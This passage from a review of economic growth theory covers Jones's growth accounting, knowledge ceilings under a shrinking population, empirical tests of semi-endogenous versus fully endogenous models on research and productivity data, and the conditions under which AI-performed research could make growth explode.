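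Jones calls this a constant growth path. Growth rates are constant, as on a balanced growth path, but only because something that cannot rise forever is rising.

He then divided the growth of American output per hour between 1950 and 1993 into five parts:

growth of output per hour = capital + production share + 0.07 × schooling + γ × research share + γ × workforce

The first term is the contribution of capital per unit of output. The second is the growth rate of the share of workers who produce goods rather than ideas. Schooling is the annual increase in average years of education, and 0.07 reflects evidence that an extra year of education raises a worker's wage by about 7 percent. The last two terms are the growth rates of the share of workers in research and of the total workforce, which together give the growth rate of research effort. Jones counted both across France, West Germany, Japan,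 the United Kingdom and the United States.

The coefficient γ (not the γ in the equation for product lines) measures how strongly income responds to research effort in the long run. In Jones's units, it equals λ/(1 − φ).

| Source | Calculation | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | – | 0.09 | 4% |
| Production share | – | −0.01 | −1% |
| Schooling | 0.07 × 0.09 years | 0.63 | 32% |
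| Research share | 0.268 × 3.6% | 0.97 | 49% |
| Workforce | 0.268 × 1.2% | 0.32 | 16% |
| Total | | 2.00 | 100% |

Population growth, the only lasting source of growth in the theory, accounts for less than a fifth of actual US growth. Schooling and the rising share of people working in research account for about 80 percent.

Jones chose γ to make the figures add up exactly, so the table shows what the theory implies if it is true, but does not test it. As a partial check, he estimated γ separately from the trends in research and productivity and got values between 0.05 and 0.33. The 0.268 he chose lies towards the top of that range. In a second calculation, which did not assume constant growth, population accounted for between 3 and 20 percent of the total. If λ is 1, a γ of 0.268 means that φ is about −2.7. That is lower than the −1 that fits when all postwar growth is counted as growth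 of knowledge, because here almost a third of that growth is attributed to schooling.

The split between lasting and temporary sources changes little even if the data contain fairly large errors. If output per hour actually grew by 3 percent a year, population's share of growth is 19 percent. If the research share rose only half as fast as the official counts show, population's share is 25 percent. The counts could plausibly be wrong in this way because they miss informal inventors, who Jones suspects included the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

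### The 2022 figures

Jones (2022) repeated the exercise for GDP per person since 1950 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calling it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He attributes 0.5 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth to schooling and 0.2 to a rise in the share of the population with jobs, mainly because more women took paid work. The other 1.3 points come from total factor productivity growth, of which he attributes 0.7 to the rising research share, 0.3 to population growth and 0.3 to better use of people's abilities.

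That last item is new. When employers keep talented people out of jobs they would be good at, the economy produces less with the same ideas. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, including Jones, had estimated that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Other research found that American manufacturing had become worse at putting resources where they are most productive, although much of that change may be measurement error. Jones describes his own figure as very uncertain.

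The division between research and population is also less certain than it looks. In 2002 Jones took the growth of the research share from data and solved for γ. In 2022 he assumed a γ of one-third and workforce growth of 1 percent, and calculated that the research share must have grown by 2 percent a year. The only fact available to determine the two unknowns, γ and the growth of the research share, is that ideas contributed about 1 point to growth. If the research share grew by 3.6 percent a year, as in the 2002 calculation, γ would be 0.22 and population would contribute 0.2 points.

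Some estimates of γ are much higher. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), a draft of the same review, cites estimates of 0.7 to 1.3 from a study of European immigration to the United States and 0.89 from a study of refugees in postwar West Germany. If γ were 0.9, population growth would explain 0.9 points of American growth, and the research share would hardly have risen. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high for the world as a whole, because a region that gains people may draw business away from other regions. The objection is reasonable, but γ, the most important number in the calculation, is still poorly known.

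### Growth after the increases stop

Once schooling, employment, the research share and the use of talent stop improving, as they eventually must, only population growth would still raise income per person. With γ at one-third and the population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by 0.3 percent a year and double about every 210 years, compared with every 35 at present.

The slowdown could be fairly quick. Jones calculated that if the research share stopped rising, productivity growth would fall from 1.46 percent a year to halfway towards its long-run rate in 21 years if λ is 1, and in 41 years if λ is one-half. Both figures assume that γ is one-third and that the population grows by 1 percent a year.

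Some of the increases have already ended or slowed. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but people born later have had slightly fewer. Growth in the number of American researchers fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With China and Russia included, it fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. Jones is unsure how much weight to give the Chinese figures, because part of China's research helps it catch up with other countries rather than producing anything new to the world.

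The share of workers doing research is still far below its limit. If 1 percent of workers do research and that share grows by 2 percent a year, it takes 115 years to reach 10 percent. Jones accepts that the increases could continue for another 50 or even 100 years, so his accounting implies that growth will slow, but not when.

### Does steady growth require a coincidence?

Jones raised an objection to his own account. If most growth came from temporary sources, they might have had to offset each other by "an amazing coincidence" to keep the total near 2 percent. He answered that they don't need to offset each other if each grows steadily. Average schooling did rise smoothly, from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993, but the American research share bulged between 1955 and 1975, when the government was spending heavily on space and defence.

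The model also smooths out such bulges, which weakens the objection. Growth of knowledge depends on the level of research effort, which changes slowly. If research effort grows by 5 percent a year for a decade instead of 3 percent, it ends up 22 percent higher than it would have been. If knowledge was initially growing by 1 percent a year, this adds a little less than 0.2 percentage points to growth by the end of the decade, too little to notice among ordinary booms and recessions. Growth also wasn't perfectly constant, since income per person grew by 2.2 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.7 percent from 1970 to 1994.

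This defence works for the postwar period but less well for the whole century and a half of steady growth. School enrolment rose only modestly in the second half of the nineteenth century, and the evidence for a rising share of engineers begins in 1900. According to the economic historian Paul David, much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising investment rate, which he called a "grand traverse". When that rise ended, schooling and research replaced it as sources of growth, and growth did not fall. Jones finds this encouraging, since another source might replace them in turn. But growth stayed steady only because one temporary source replaced another at about the right time and with about the right strength, and his model doesn't explain why that happened.

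Young's product-line model avoids this problem for research, but it does not explain why rising schooling left no visible mark on growth.

### Why knowledge reaches a ceiling when the population shrinks

The long-run rate of 0.3 percent assumes that the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asked what happens if it shrinks. The long-run formula λn/(1 − φ) no longer applies, because it would give a negative rate and knowledge in the model never decreases. The idea production function has to be solved directly.

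Suppose that the number of researchers changes at the same rate n as the population, starting from R₀, and that knowledge starts at A₀ and initially grows at rate g₀. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A^(−φ) gives

A^(−φ) × dA/dt = δ × R₀^λ × e^(λnt)

Integrating both sides over time then gives

(A/A₀)^(1−φ) = 1 + [(1 − φ) × g₀/(λn)] × (e^(λnt) − 1)

If n is positive, the exponential term grows without limit, and so does knowledge. If n is negative, the exponential term shrinks to zero, and knowledge approaches a ceiling of

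A₀ × [1 + (1 − φ) × g₀/(λ × |n|)]^(1/(1−φ))

where |n| is the rate of decline. Income per person depends on knowledge, so it levels off too. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

If the number of researchers keeps falling at a steady rate, the total amount of research still to come is finite. If there are a million researchers now and their number falls by 1 percent a year, they will supply only 100 million more years of work in total, however long people survive. If the number stayed at a million, they would supply that much every century.

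The table shows the level of knowledge, which starts at 1, assuming φ is −2, λ is 1 and knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year.

| Years | Population grows 1% a year | Constant population | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.59 |

The effect of a shrinking population is quite mild over the next century, though dramatic over several. After 100 years, the shrinking population is 10 percent behind the constant one and 22 percent behind the growing one.

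Growth also stalls when φ is 1, as in Romer's model. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income in that model approaches a ceiling of e^(g₀/|n|), or 2.7 times its initial level. That is a rise of 170 percent. With values of φ and λ that fit later evidence on falling research productivity, Jones finds that income eventually rises by 60 to 90 percent. He reports that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling with those values, and about 250 years in Romer's model. However, his formulas give those times for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. At the 1 percent rate he uses for the ceilings, they give 49 to 73 years, and 97 years in Romer's model.

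This result does not always hold in the simple product-line models. If the number of products falls in proportion to the population, each product keeps the same number of researchers, and with φ equal to 1 its quality improves at a constant rate. People then keep getting richer, although they have fewer products to choose from. Whether φ is 1 for a single product therefore matters even more when the population is shrinking than when it is growing.

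Land could also raise the ceiling, since fewer people would share it. In Kremer's production function, if land's share is 5 percent and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, this adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth indefinitely. Jones doubts that this could continue, and asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth's resources would have an extremely high income. If people cannot easily replace labour with land, the gain is limited. Machines do not change the result either, because they wear out by perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, faster than any likely fall in population. More worryingly, these calculations leave out the possibility that people may forget what they know, as the Tasmanians did. If knowledge decays at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population eventually fall.

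### When the population might start to shrink

*Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) still reported in July 2026 that the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in 2084. The UN (2024) expects world population to fall only to 10.2 billion by 2100. This initial decline would be less than 0.1 percent a year, much slower than in Jones's examples.

These totals understate how far fertility has fallen. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the world average is 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It also reports that fertility in more than half of all countries is below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant. Population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children, as Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* explains.

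Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think world fertility has probably already dropped below replacement level. They project that world population will peak at only 9.0 billion, in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They found fertility trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting halt in any of them. The gap of almost three decades between the two forecasts shows how uncertain future birth rates are.

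In Jones's theory, the relevant population is that of the countries producing new ideas, and it may peak sooner than the world's. Between 2015 and 2020, fertility was 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.6 in Germany and 1.4 in Japan.

### Whether policy could come too late

Jones also built a version of the model in which parents choose how many children to have. They have too few because they ignore the chance that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else. He set the model so that the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year if nothing changes. The best policy would make it grow by 1.16 percent a year, with income per person rising by 0.43 percent a year forever.

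But if society waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even a government that wants the best outcome for each generation will let the population decline, and growth will end. By then there is so much knowledge relative to the number of people that an additional child's ideas add almost nothing.

With Jones's parameter values, an economy whose productivity now grows by 1 percent a year would take about 240 years to reach this trap. Under the alternative, parents would also have to spend 46 percent of their time having and raising children, instead of one-eighth. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and the trap is best understood as a reason why delay could matter, not as an estimate of how long governments have to act.

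### Talent not yet drawn into research

Several things could keep economic growth going despite a falling population. Medicine might reduce mortality enough for the population to grow even with low fertility, groups that have many children might become a larger share of the population, or machines might take over research. Many people who could do research also never get the chance, and Jones can quantify this untapped supply of researchers better than the other factors.

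The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have at least that many. Jones thinks economic development could multiply the number of researchers by three or even seven. If γ is one-third, this would eventually raise income by 44 or 91 percent. If half the gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

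Women are another potential source of inventors. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. Jean-Félix Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could raise annual American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century. Alexander Bell and colleagues found that children who come into contact with inventors are much more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this contact than other children with the same maths scores.

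These gains are large compared with the 0.3 percent a year that population growth would provide. Adding the highest estimates to that 0.3 percent gives about 1 percent a year, half the historical rate. But the gains would come from raising the share of people who do research, as has already been happening, and they too must end. In a shrinking population, knowledge would still approach a limit, though a higher one. With φ at −2 and a population that falls by 1 percent a year, starting with three times as many researchers raises that limit by 36 percent, and starting with seven times as many raises it by 77 percent.

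## 2007 to 2026: tests of the rival models on research and productivity data

Whether growth would fade in a shrinking population and whether research policy can change growth permanently both depend largely on φ. By the 2000s, economists had two explanations for why growth had stayed steady while research expanded, and half a century of data to compare them with.

Productivity growth depends on the growth of research input in semi-endogenous models, and on research as a share of the economy in fully endogenous models without strong scale effects. If a country's research stays at a constant share of GDP but grows more slowly than it used to, the semi-endogenous models predict that productivity growth will fall, while the fully endogenous ones predict that it will stay the same.

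### Ha and Howitt's comparison

The United States between 1950 and 2000 looks like such a country. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006, final version 2007), Ha and Howitt compared US productivity growth with several measures of research. Howitt had developed one of the fully endogenous models. The five countries in the table are France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

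| Measure | Average | Trend per year, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | 1.40% | −0.75% |
| Growth in number of researchers, five countries | 4.73% | −2.9% |
| Growth in number of US researchers | 4.20% | −3.1% |
| US research spending as a share of GDP | 2.43% | +0.4% |
| US researchers per US worker | 0.67% | +1.3% |
| Researchers in five countries per US worker | 1.23% | +2.0% |

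Growth in the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds, while productivity growth had no significant trend. Research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP from 1957 to 2000. Both facts fit the fully endogenous models.

The last two rows fit them less well. The trend lines imply that US researchers roughly doubled as a share of US workers over the fifty years, and that researchers in all five countries tripled relative to US workers. If product lines grow in proportion to the workforce and λ is 1, productivity growth should have doubled or tripled too. Ha and Howitt point out that the number of lines could instead depend on purchasing power, which would make research spending as a share of GDP the right measure. That is reasonable, but the theory still fits only some of the measures it allows.

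Ha and Howitt also tested for cointegration. Two series that both drift upward are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a constant average, which suggests a lasting relationship between them. With steady productivity growth, a semi-endogenous model implies that the logarithms of productivity and research input are cointegrated. A fully endogenous model implies that research and the size of the economy are cointegrated, so the research share always returns to the same level. Ha and Howitt found the second relationship but not the first. They noted that failing to detect a relationship does not prove that none exists.

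Finally, they estimated both models on data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity from then until 2000, using the actual research figures. The fully endogenous model did better in eleven of twelve comparisons, and its average error was about half as large. The semi-endogenous model kept predicting a slowdown, but productivity growth rose over the last quarter of the century. Within the years used for estimation, neither model fitted much better than a straight line.

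The end date of 2000 helped the fully endogenous model, because it came at the end of a boom. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, income per person in the United States grew by only 0.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2016. The financial crisis probably accounts for part of this slowdown, but it was like the one the semi-endogenous model had predicted, though it came later than predicted.

The trends also depend on whether one counts military and space research, which grew very fast in the 1950s and early 1960s. Without it, growth in the number of researchers no longer has a significant downward trend, and research spending rises steadily as a share of GDP. Ha and Howitt concede that on this measure the trends favour semi-endogenous growth, although the cointegration tests and forecasts still do not. They prefer to include military research because much of the modern computer and aeronautics industries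 came out of it. This is a good reason, but some of that research may have taken decades to affect productivity, and their tests do not allow for such a delay.

### Longer and wider samples

Jakob Madsen and his coauthors ran similar tests on more countries and longer periods. Herzer (2020) reviews their work and others' in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*. In a 2008 study of international data, Madsen found strong evidence that research moves with the size of the economy and only weak evidence that it moves with productivity. Studies of India, of the fast-growing Asian economies and of four centuries of British growth reached similar conclusions. In a 2015 study using data from 1870 to 2010, Madsen and James Ang estimated φ to be close to 1.

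Herzer examined 17 studies that compared the theories. Nine favour the fully endogenous models and one favours the semi-endogenous model. Three support a hybrid in which φ is below 1 and the number of product lines grows more slowly than the economy. Another three contradict all of these models, for example by estimating φ to be above 1. The last study is evidence against the semi-endogenous model but does not clearly support another.

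The number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share the same weaknesses. Some of the data are sparse. For India, the number of researchers between 1950 and 1990 is available only once a decade, and for China there are no research figures for 1961 to 1977. The studies filled such gaps by interpolation, which can hide a real connection between research and productivity.

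A more serious problem is that the usual test for whether a series returns to a fixed average can give the wrong answer. The test has to allow for the influence of earlier years on the current one, and the researcher must choose how many earlier years to include. Herzer applied it to Jones's figures for the share of American workers in research, which tripled between 1950 and 1993. With one earlier year, the number that standard procedures select, the test showed the share returning to a fixed average, but with four it did not. Several of the studies that favour the fully endogenous models rely on this test, but its results are weak evidence that the research share was stable, because it can classify a share that tripled as stable.

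Many studies also measure knowledge by counting patents. Herzer calculates that the stock of American patent applications grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. If knowledge had grown at that rate, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent. This mismatch matters because the estimates of φ close to 1 come mainly from patent data. A 2018 meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira puts the average estimate from patent studies slightly below 1. Those studies mostly show that countries with many old patents also obtain many new ones.

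Herzer then ran new tests on the United States from 1981 to 2014 and on 19 other rich countries, using counts of researchers without interpolated values. The share of workers in research rose in every country, but productivity growth did not. Productivity and the number of researchers were cointegrated, while researchers and total employment were not. This is the reverse of what Ha and Howitt found. But 34 years is a short period for detecting long-run relationships. And when Herzer used research spending instead of the number of researchers, the data supported neither theory.

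### Research productivity within product lines

All of these tests rely on a guess about how many product lines an economy has. If total research rises fivefold and growth does not change, research may have become harder, or it may be spread over five times as many lines. Following a single line is the obvious way to tell. If φ is 1 and the growing number of product lines explains the missing acceleration, a given amount of research on one product should always improve it at the same percentage rate.

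Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the product's quality or output / effective number of researchers

In the idea production function with λ equal to 1, research productivity is δ × A^(φ−1), which falls over time if φ is below 1. The study estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired.

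The chip industry is their best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. The industry kept this up for half a century, but Bloom and colleagues found that doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of more than 35 companies, counting spending by conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba in proportion to the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. If φ were 1, an 18-fold increase in research should have raised the growth of chip density from 35 to about 630 percent a year.

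The table comes from the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2019). It uses a cautious version of the calculation, which assumes that the cost of a good researcher rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate incomes. The average graduate may become less able as more people go to college, so graduate incomes may understate how fast that cost has risen.

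| Case | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry productivity | 1975–2011 | 4.6% | 0.3 |
| US agricultural productivity | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.2% to 8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4% to 6.3% | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.3% to 5.1% | 2.6 to 5.7 |
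| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.3% to 2.4% | −1.7 to 1.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 2.5% | – |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 10.1% | 1.0 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 2.5 |

The range for each crop reflects narrower and broader counts of the relevant research. By one of these counts, cotton research became more productive, so the paper's statement that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is slightly too strong. Research productivity fell in almost every other case.

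The last column divides the fall in research productivity by the growth of knowledge, which gives 1 − φ. Research productivity in chips fell quickly, but chip density rose so much faster that 1 − φ is only 0.2. Each doubling of density made the next percentage improvement about 15 percent harder. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year without the extra wage adjustment, one point more than with it. The economy's productivity grew by about 1.65 percent a year, so 1 − φ is about 3.1 and φ is about −2.1. Each doubling of productivity then means the next percentage gain takes nearly nine times as much research.

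Averaging these values across products would be wrong, because φ depends on the units used to measure each product. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its density, the same data give a 1 − φ of 0.4 instead of 0.2. "Harder" means that a given percentage gain takes more research. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip increased enormously.

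The cases differ in quality. Average crop yields, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, are a physical measure, but they depend on weather, pests and what farmers buy as well as on better seeds. For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted newly approved compounds. Research effort rose ninefold after 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then recovered, leaving a total fall by a factor of five by 2014. Because a simple count gives minor and major drugs equal weight, Bloom and colleagues also compared falls in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications on each.

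The firm data are the most doubtful. Research productivity rose in only 12 percent of 469 listed firms observed over three decades, and stayed roughly constant in 4 percent. But Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm shrank, arguing that innovation does not cause negative growth. A firm may also grow quickly when it is young and slowly once it dominates its market, whether or not its researchers are running out of ideas.

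Clancy reviewed the debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant progress when economists measure it this way. The website Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund obtained similar results outside the United States with the same method in 2020. In another review, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy attributes the original paper's wider fame to this finding and not to its test of growth models.

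The evidence from individual product lines counts strongly against the simplest fully endogenous models, which need φ to equal 1 within each line. It is weaker evidence against models in which new technologies replace old ones, such as that of Aghion and his coauthors. Chips and corn have survived as product lines for decades, so their easy improvements may be gone while newer lines keep growth going. Ruling this out requires data for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues also find a large decline in research productivity there, but unmeasured growth in the number of lines can again explain it.

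### Whether the figures measure research correctly

Most later criticism concerns either how research is measured or whether slower productivity growth implies that ideas are getting scarcer. Assuming that researchers' pay rises one percentage point a year faster lowers the estimated growth of research, and reduces 1 − φ for the whole economy from 3.1 to 2.5. If the figures overstate the annual growth of research by more than that, each additional point would lower 1 − φ by another 0.6. For φ to reach 1, research must have grown about five points a year more slowly than the figures indicate, which means it has hardly grown since 1930.

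An error that large is implausible, but a smaller one is likely. The informal inventors whom official statistics miss were probably more important in 1930 than they are now, and firms may have reclassified some of their ordinary engineering as research. Both would make research appear to have grown faster than it did. Ha and Howitt also thought the official measures were too narrow.

Other errors would work in the opposite direction. Research spending covers equipment as well as labour, and computers have become far cheaper relative to wages, so dividing all spending by wages understates how much research a laboratory can now do. The main estimate also counts only American research. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, and Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity falls by as much or more when they use such broader measures.

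### Scarcer ideas or slower use of them

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the interpretation. Bloom and his coauthors do not observe ideas. They observe growth and the number of researchers, and infer how productive the researchers must have been. But growth per researcher is the product of two things:

growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

Growth per researcher can fall because researchers find fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to output. An idea may add less because it is smaller, because the firm that owns it does not expand, because competitors cannot copy it, or because workers and capital stay in less productive firms. The idea production function leaves out firm expansion, copying, and the movement of workers and capital, so if these slowed, the estimate of φ would wrongly attribute the lost growth to research.

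Patent figures give this objection some support. Jones points out that the number of patents in the United States has more than quadrupled since about 1980, while growth has been roughly stable. The growth rates he reports for American researchers imply that their number rose about 2.6-fold between 1981 and 2014. If patents are ideas, the average researcher now finds more ideas than before, but each idea contributes much less to growth. However, some of the patents went to foreign inventors, and firms may now patent smaller inventions or use patents mainly to block competitors. Herzer's comparison of patents with output suggests that a patent is worth less than it used to be, but does not show why.

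Slow adoption of ideas cannot easily explain why progress in chips takes 18 times as much research, because a manufacturer's ability to fit more transistors on a chip does not depend much on whether capital moves to the best firms. Crop yields, by contrast, depend on farmers adopting new seeds, drug approvals depend on regulators, and economy-wide productivity depends on much else besides new ideas. The case that ideas have become harder to find is therefore strongest for chips, where 1 − φ is only 0.2, and weakest for the whole economy, where it is 3.1. Part of the economy-wide figure could well reflect poorer use of ideas.

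### What the estimates have in common

The disagreement about φ is smaller than it appears once λ is taken into account, because long-run data on productivity and research mainly identify the ratio λ/(1 − φ). This ratio, which Jones called γ, is the long-run response of productivity to research.

Herzer, for example, reports a φ of 0.66 and a λ of 0.13 for the United States, and a φ of 0.93 and a λ of 0.01 for the other countries. These values of φ look very different from −2.1, but they are unreliable because his equation uses the growth rate of productivity where the theory requires the logarithm of that rate. A rise in growth from 1 to 2 percent is one percentage point on the first scale and a doubling on the second. The difference in scale changes λ and 1 − φ by the same factor, so the separate estimates are affected but the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is not. That ratio is 0.375 for the United States,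 close to the 0.32 that follows from Bloom and his coauthors' figure of 3.1.

The next table converts the main estimates to this ratio and gives the φ that each implies if λ is 1. The last two columns apply these estimates to the ancient economy. The estimates use slightly different definitions of productivity, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | λ/(1 − φ) | φ if λ = 1 | Ancient exponent, land share 1/3 | Ancient exponent, land share 1/10 |
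|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| Bloom and colleagues, faster wage growth | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ha and Howitt | 0.26 | −2.8 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| Herzer, United States | 0.375 | −1.7 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Herzer, 19 other countries | 0.17 | −4.8 | −0.94 | 0.42 |

### Can the modern φ explain ancient acceleration?

In Kremer's Malthusian model, population growth accelerates only if the exponent on population, λ − ν(1 − φ), is above zero, where ν is land's share of income. With 1 − φ at 3.1, λ at 1 and a land share of one-third, the exponent is

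1 − 3.1/3 = −0.03

or about zero. The growing difficulty of discovery then cancels the whole effect of having more inventors, and population grows at a constant rate. With a land share of one-tenth, the exponent is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, or about 0.7, and growth accelerates.

Rearranging the condition shows that the exponent is positive whenever λ/(1 − φ) exceeds ν. Whether the ancient loop accelerates therefore depends on this ratio, which modern data can measure, and not on λ separately. At a land share of one-third, estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of the threshold. At one-tenth, all are above it, and at the 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for preindustrial England, all are below it.

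Even an exponent of 0.7 would explain only part of the acceleration. With that exponent, the roughly 15-fold rise in world population between AD 1 and 1950 would have made population grow about six times as fast. It actually grew about 40 times as fast in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first millennium. Kremer's estimates of the exponent were mostly around 1 or higher.

A single value of φ could therefore fit all of history, but only if land mattered less than the English evidence suggests, or if something besides population also increased invention, such as the rising share of inventors in Jones's simulation.

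The check does not show that discovery once worked differently. The modern estimate is based on paid research, while Kremer's model treats everyone as a possible inventor. If total research effort, including informal invention, has grown three percentage points a year more slowly than the official figures, 1 − φ is about 1.3, and the exponent at a land share of one-third rises to almost 0.6. If ideas have been put to use more slowly in recent decades, the modern φ would also be too low for this purpose. Finally, φ may not be constant, and the American data cover only about a fourfold rise in productivity, all at levels far above those of the ancient world.

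### How much fifty years of data can settle

In *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, Atkeson and Burstein (2011) built a model that includes several standard growth models as special cases. They found that two numbers largely determine how productivity responds to a research policy: how much growth immediately rises when firms invest more in innovation, and how strongly today's knowledge helps later research. A few decades of data can help estimate the immediate response, but the effect on later research takes much longer to appear.

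In a semi-endogenous model, growth approaches its long-run rate slowly, especially when researchers duplicate much of each other's work, which lowers λ. If research grows by 4 percent a year, half of a small gap between current and long-run growth closes in 17 years when λ is 1, but in 69 years when λ is one-quarter. Ha and Howitt's fifty-year sample could therefore be long enough to reveal a slowdown or much too short.

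Suppose productivity has been growing by 1.4 percent a year and research by 4.7 percent. Research growth then drops to 2 percent, while research's share of the economy stays constant. A fully endogenous model predicts that productivity growth will stay at 1.4 percent. In a semi-endogenous model with λ/(1 − φ) at 0.3, it falls towards 0.6 percent. The table shows average productivity growth after the change. The last column gives the standard error of that average if annual growth varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

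| Years after the change | Fully endogenous | Semi-endogenous, λ = 1/2 | Semi-endogenous, λ = 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.40% | 1.22% | 1.11% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1.40% | 1.11% | 0.97% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.40% | 0.97% | 0.83% | 0.20 |

After 25 years the theories' predictions differ by less than one standard error, and after 50 years by 1 to 1.5 standard errors. The averages would clearly distinguish the theories only after about a century, provided nothing else that affects growth had changed. Romer's original equation was much easier to reject because it predicted that growth would rise fivefold.

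Ha and Howitt argue that if transitions take this long, the long-run predictions of semi-endogenous theory cannot be tested with the available data and have little relevance for policy. They are right about testing, but the slow transition matters for policy in a different way, because a change in research continues to affect growth for decades under either theory. With λ/(1 − φ) at 0.32, permanently doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent in a semi-endogenous model, while the gain has no limit in a fully endogenous model. But a government deciding how much research to fund over the next twenty years would have little evidence to tell the two models apart.

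## 2017 to 2026: what the models predict if machines do the research

In Jones's 1995 model, growth cannot accelerate forever because better technology does not produce more researchers. If machines could do research, a richer economy could buy more of them, and better technology would let each one do more. The same equations could then produce explosive growth, even with φ below 1.

The feedback resembles the ancient one between ideas and people, with machines in place of inventors. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Aghion, Jones and Jones first circulated in 2017, derives the conditions under which this feedback makes growth explode.

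### When better technology multiplies research effort

The first condition applies to software that does research. How much it does depends on compute, the processing power available to run it, and on how efficiently it uses that power. The philosopher Toby Ord multiplies the two to get research effort. In the notation used so far, the equation in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

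R = C × A

where C is compute and A is efficiency. A program that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

If compute stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Growth therefore accelerates, and A becomes infinite in finite time, if λ + φ exceeds 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ alone would have to exceed 1.

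The condition is the same as requiring λ/(1 − φ) to exceed 1, so that doubling research eventually more than doubles technology. For the whole economy, estimates of this ratio run from 0.17 to 0.40. Bloom and his coauthors' data imply that 1 − φ is 3.1. If λ is 1 and general technological progress improves machine researchers at the same rate as everything else, then λ + φ is −1.1, far below the required 1. Automation would then make the slowdown in growth gentler but not prevent it. Each doubling of technology would divide its growth rate by 4.3, compared with 8.6 for a fixed number of human researchers.

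Growth could still be very fast for a time, because compute can grow much faster than any population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its argument on this difference. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI systems contribute about as much cognitive labour as people, total research effort should start to grow much faster.

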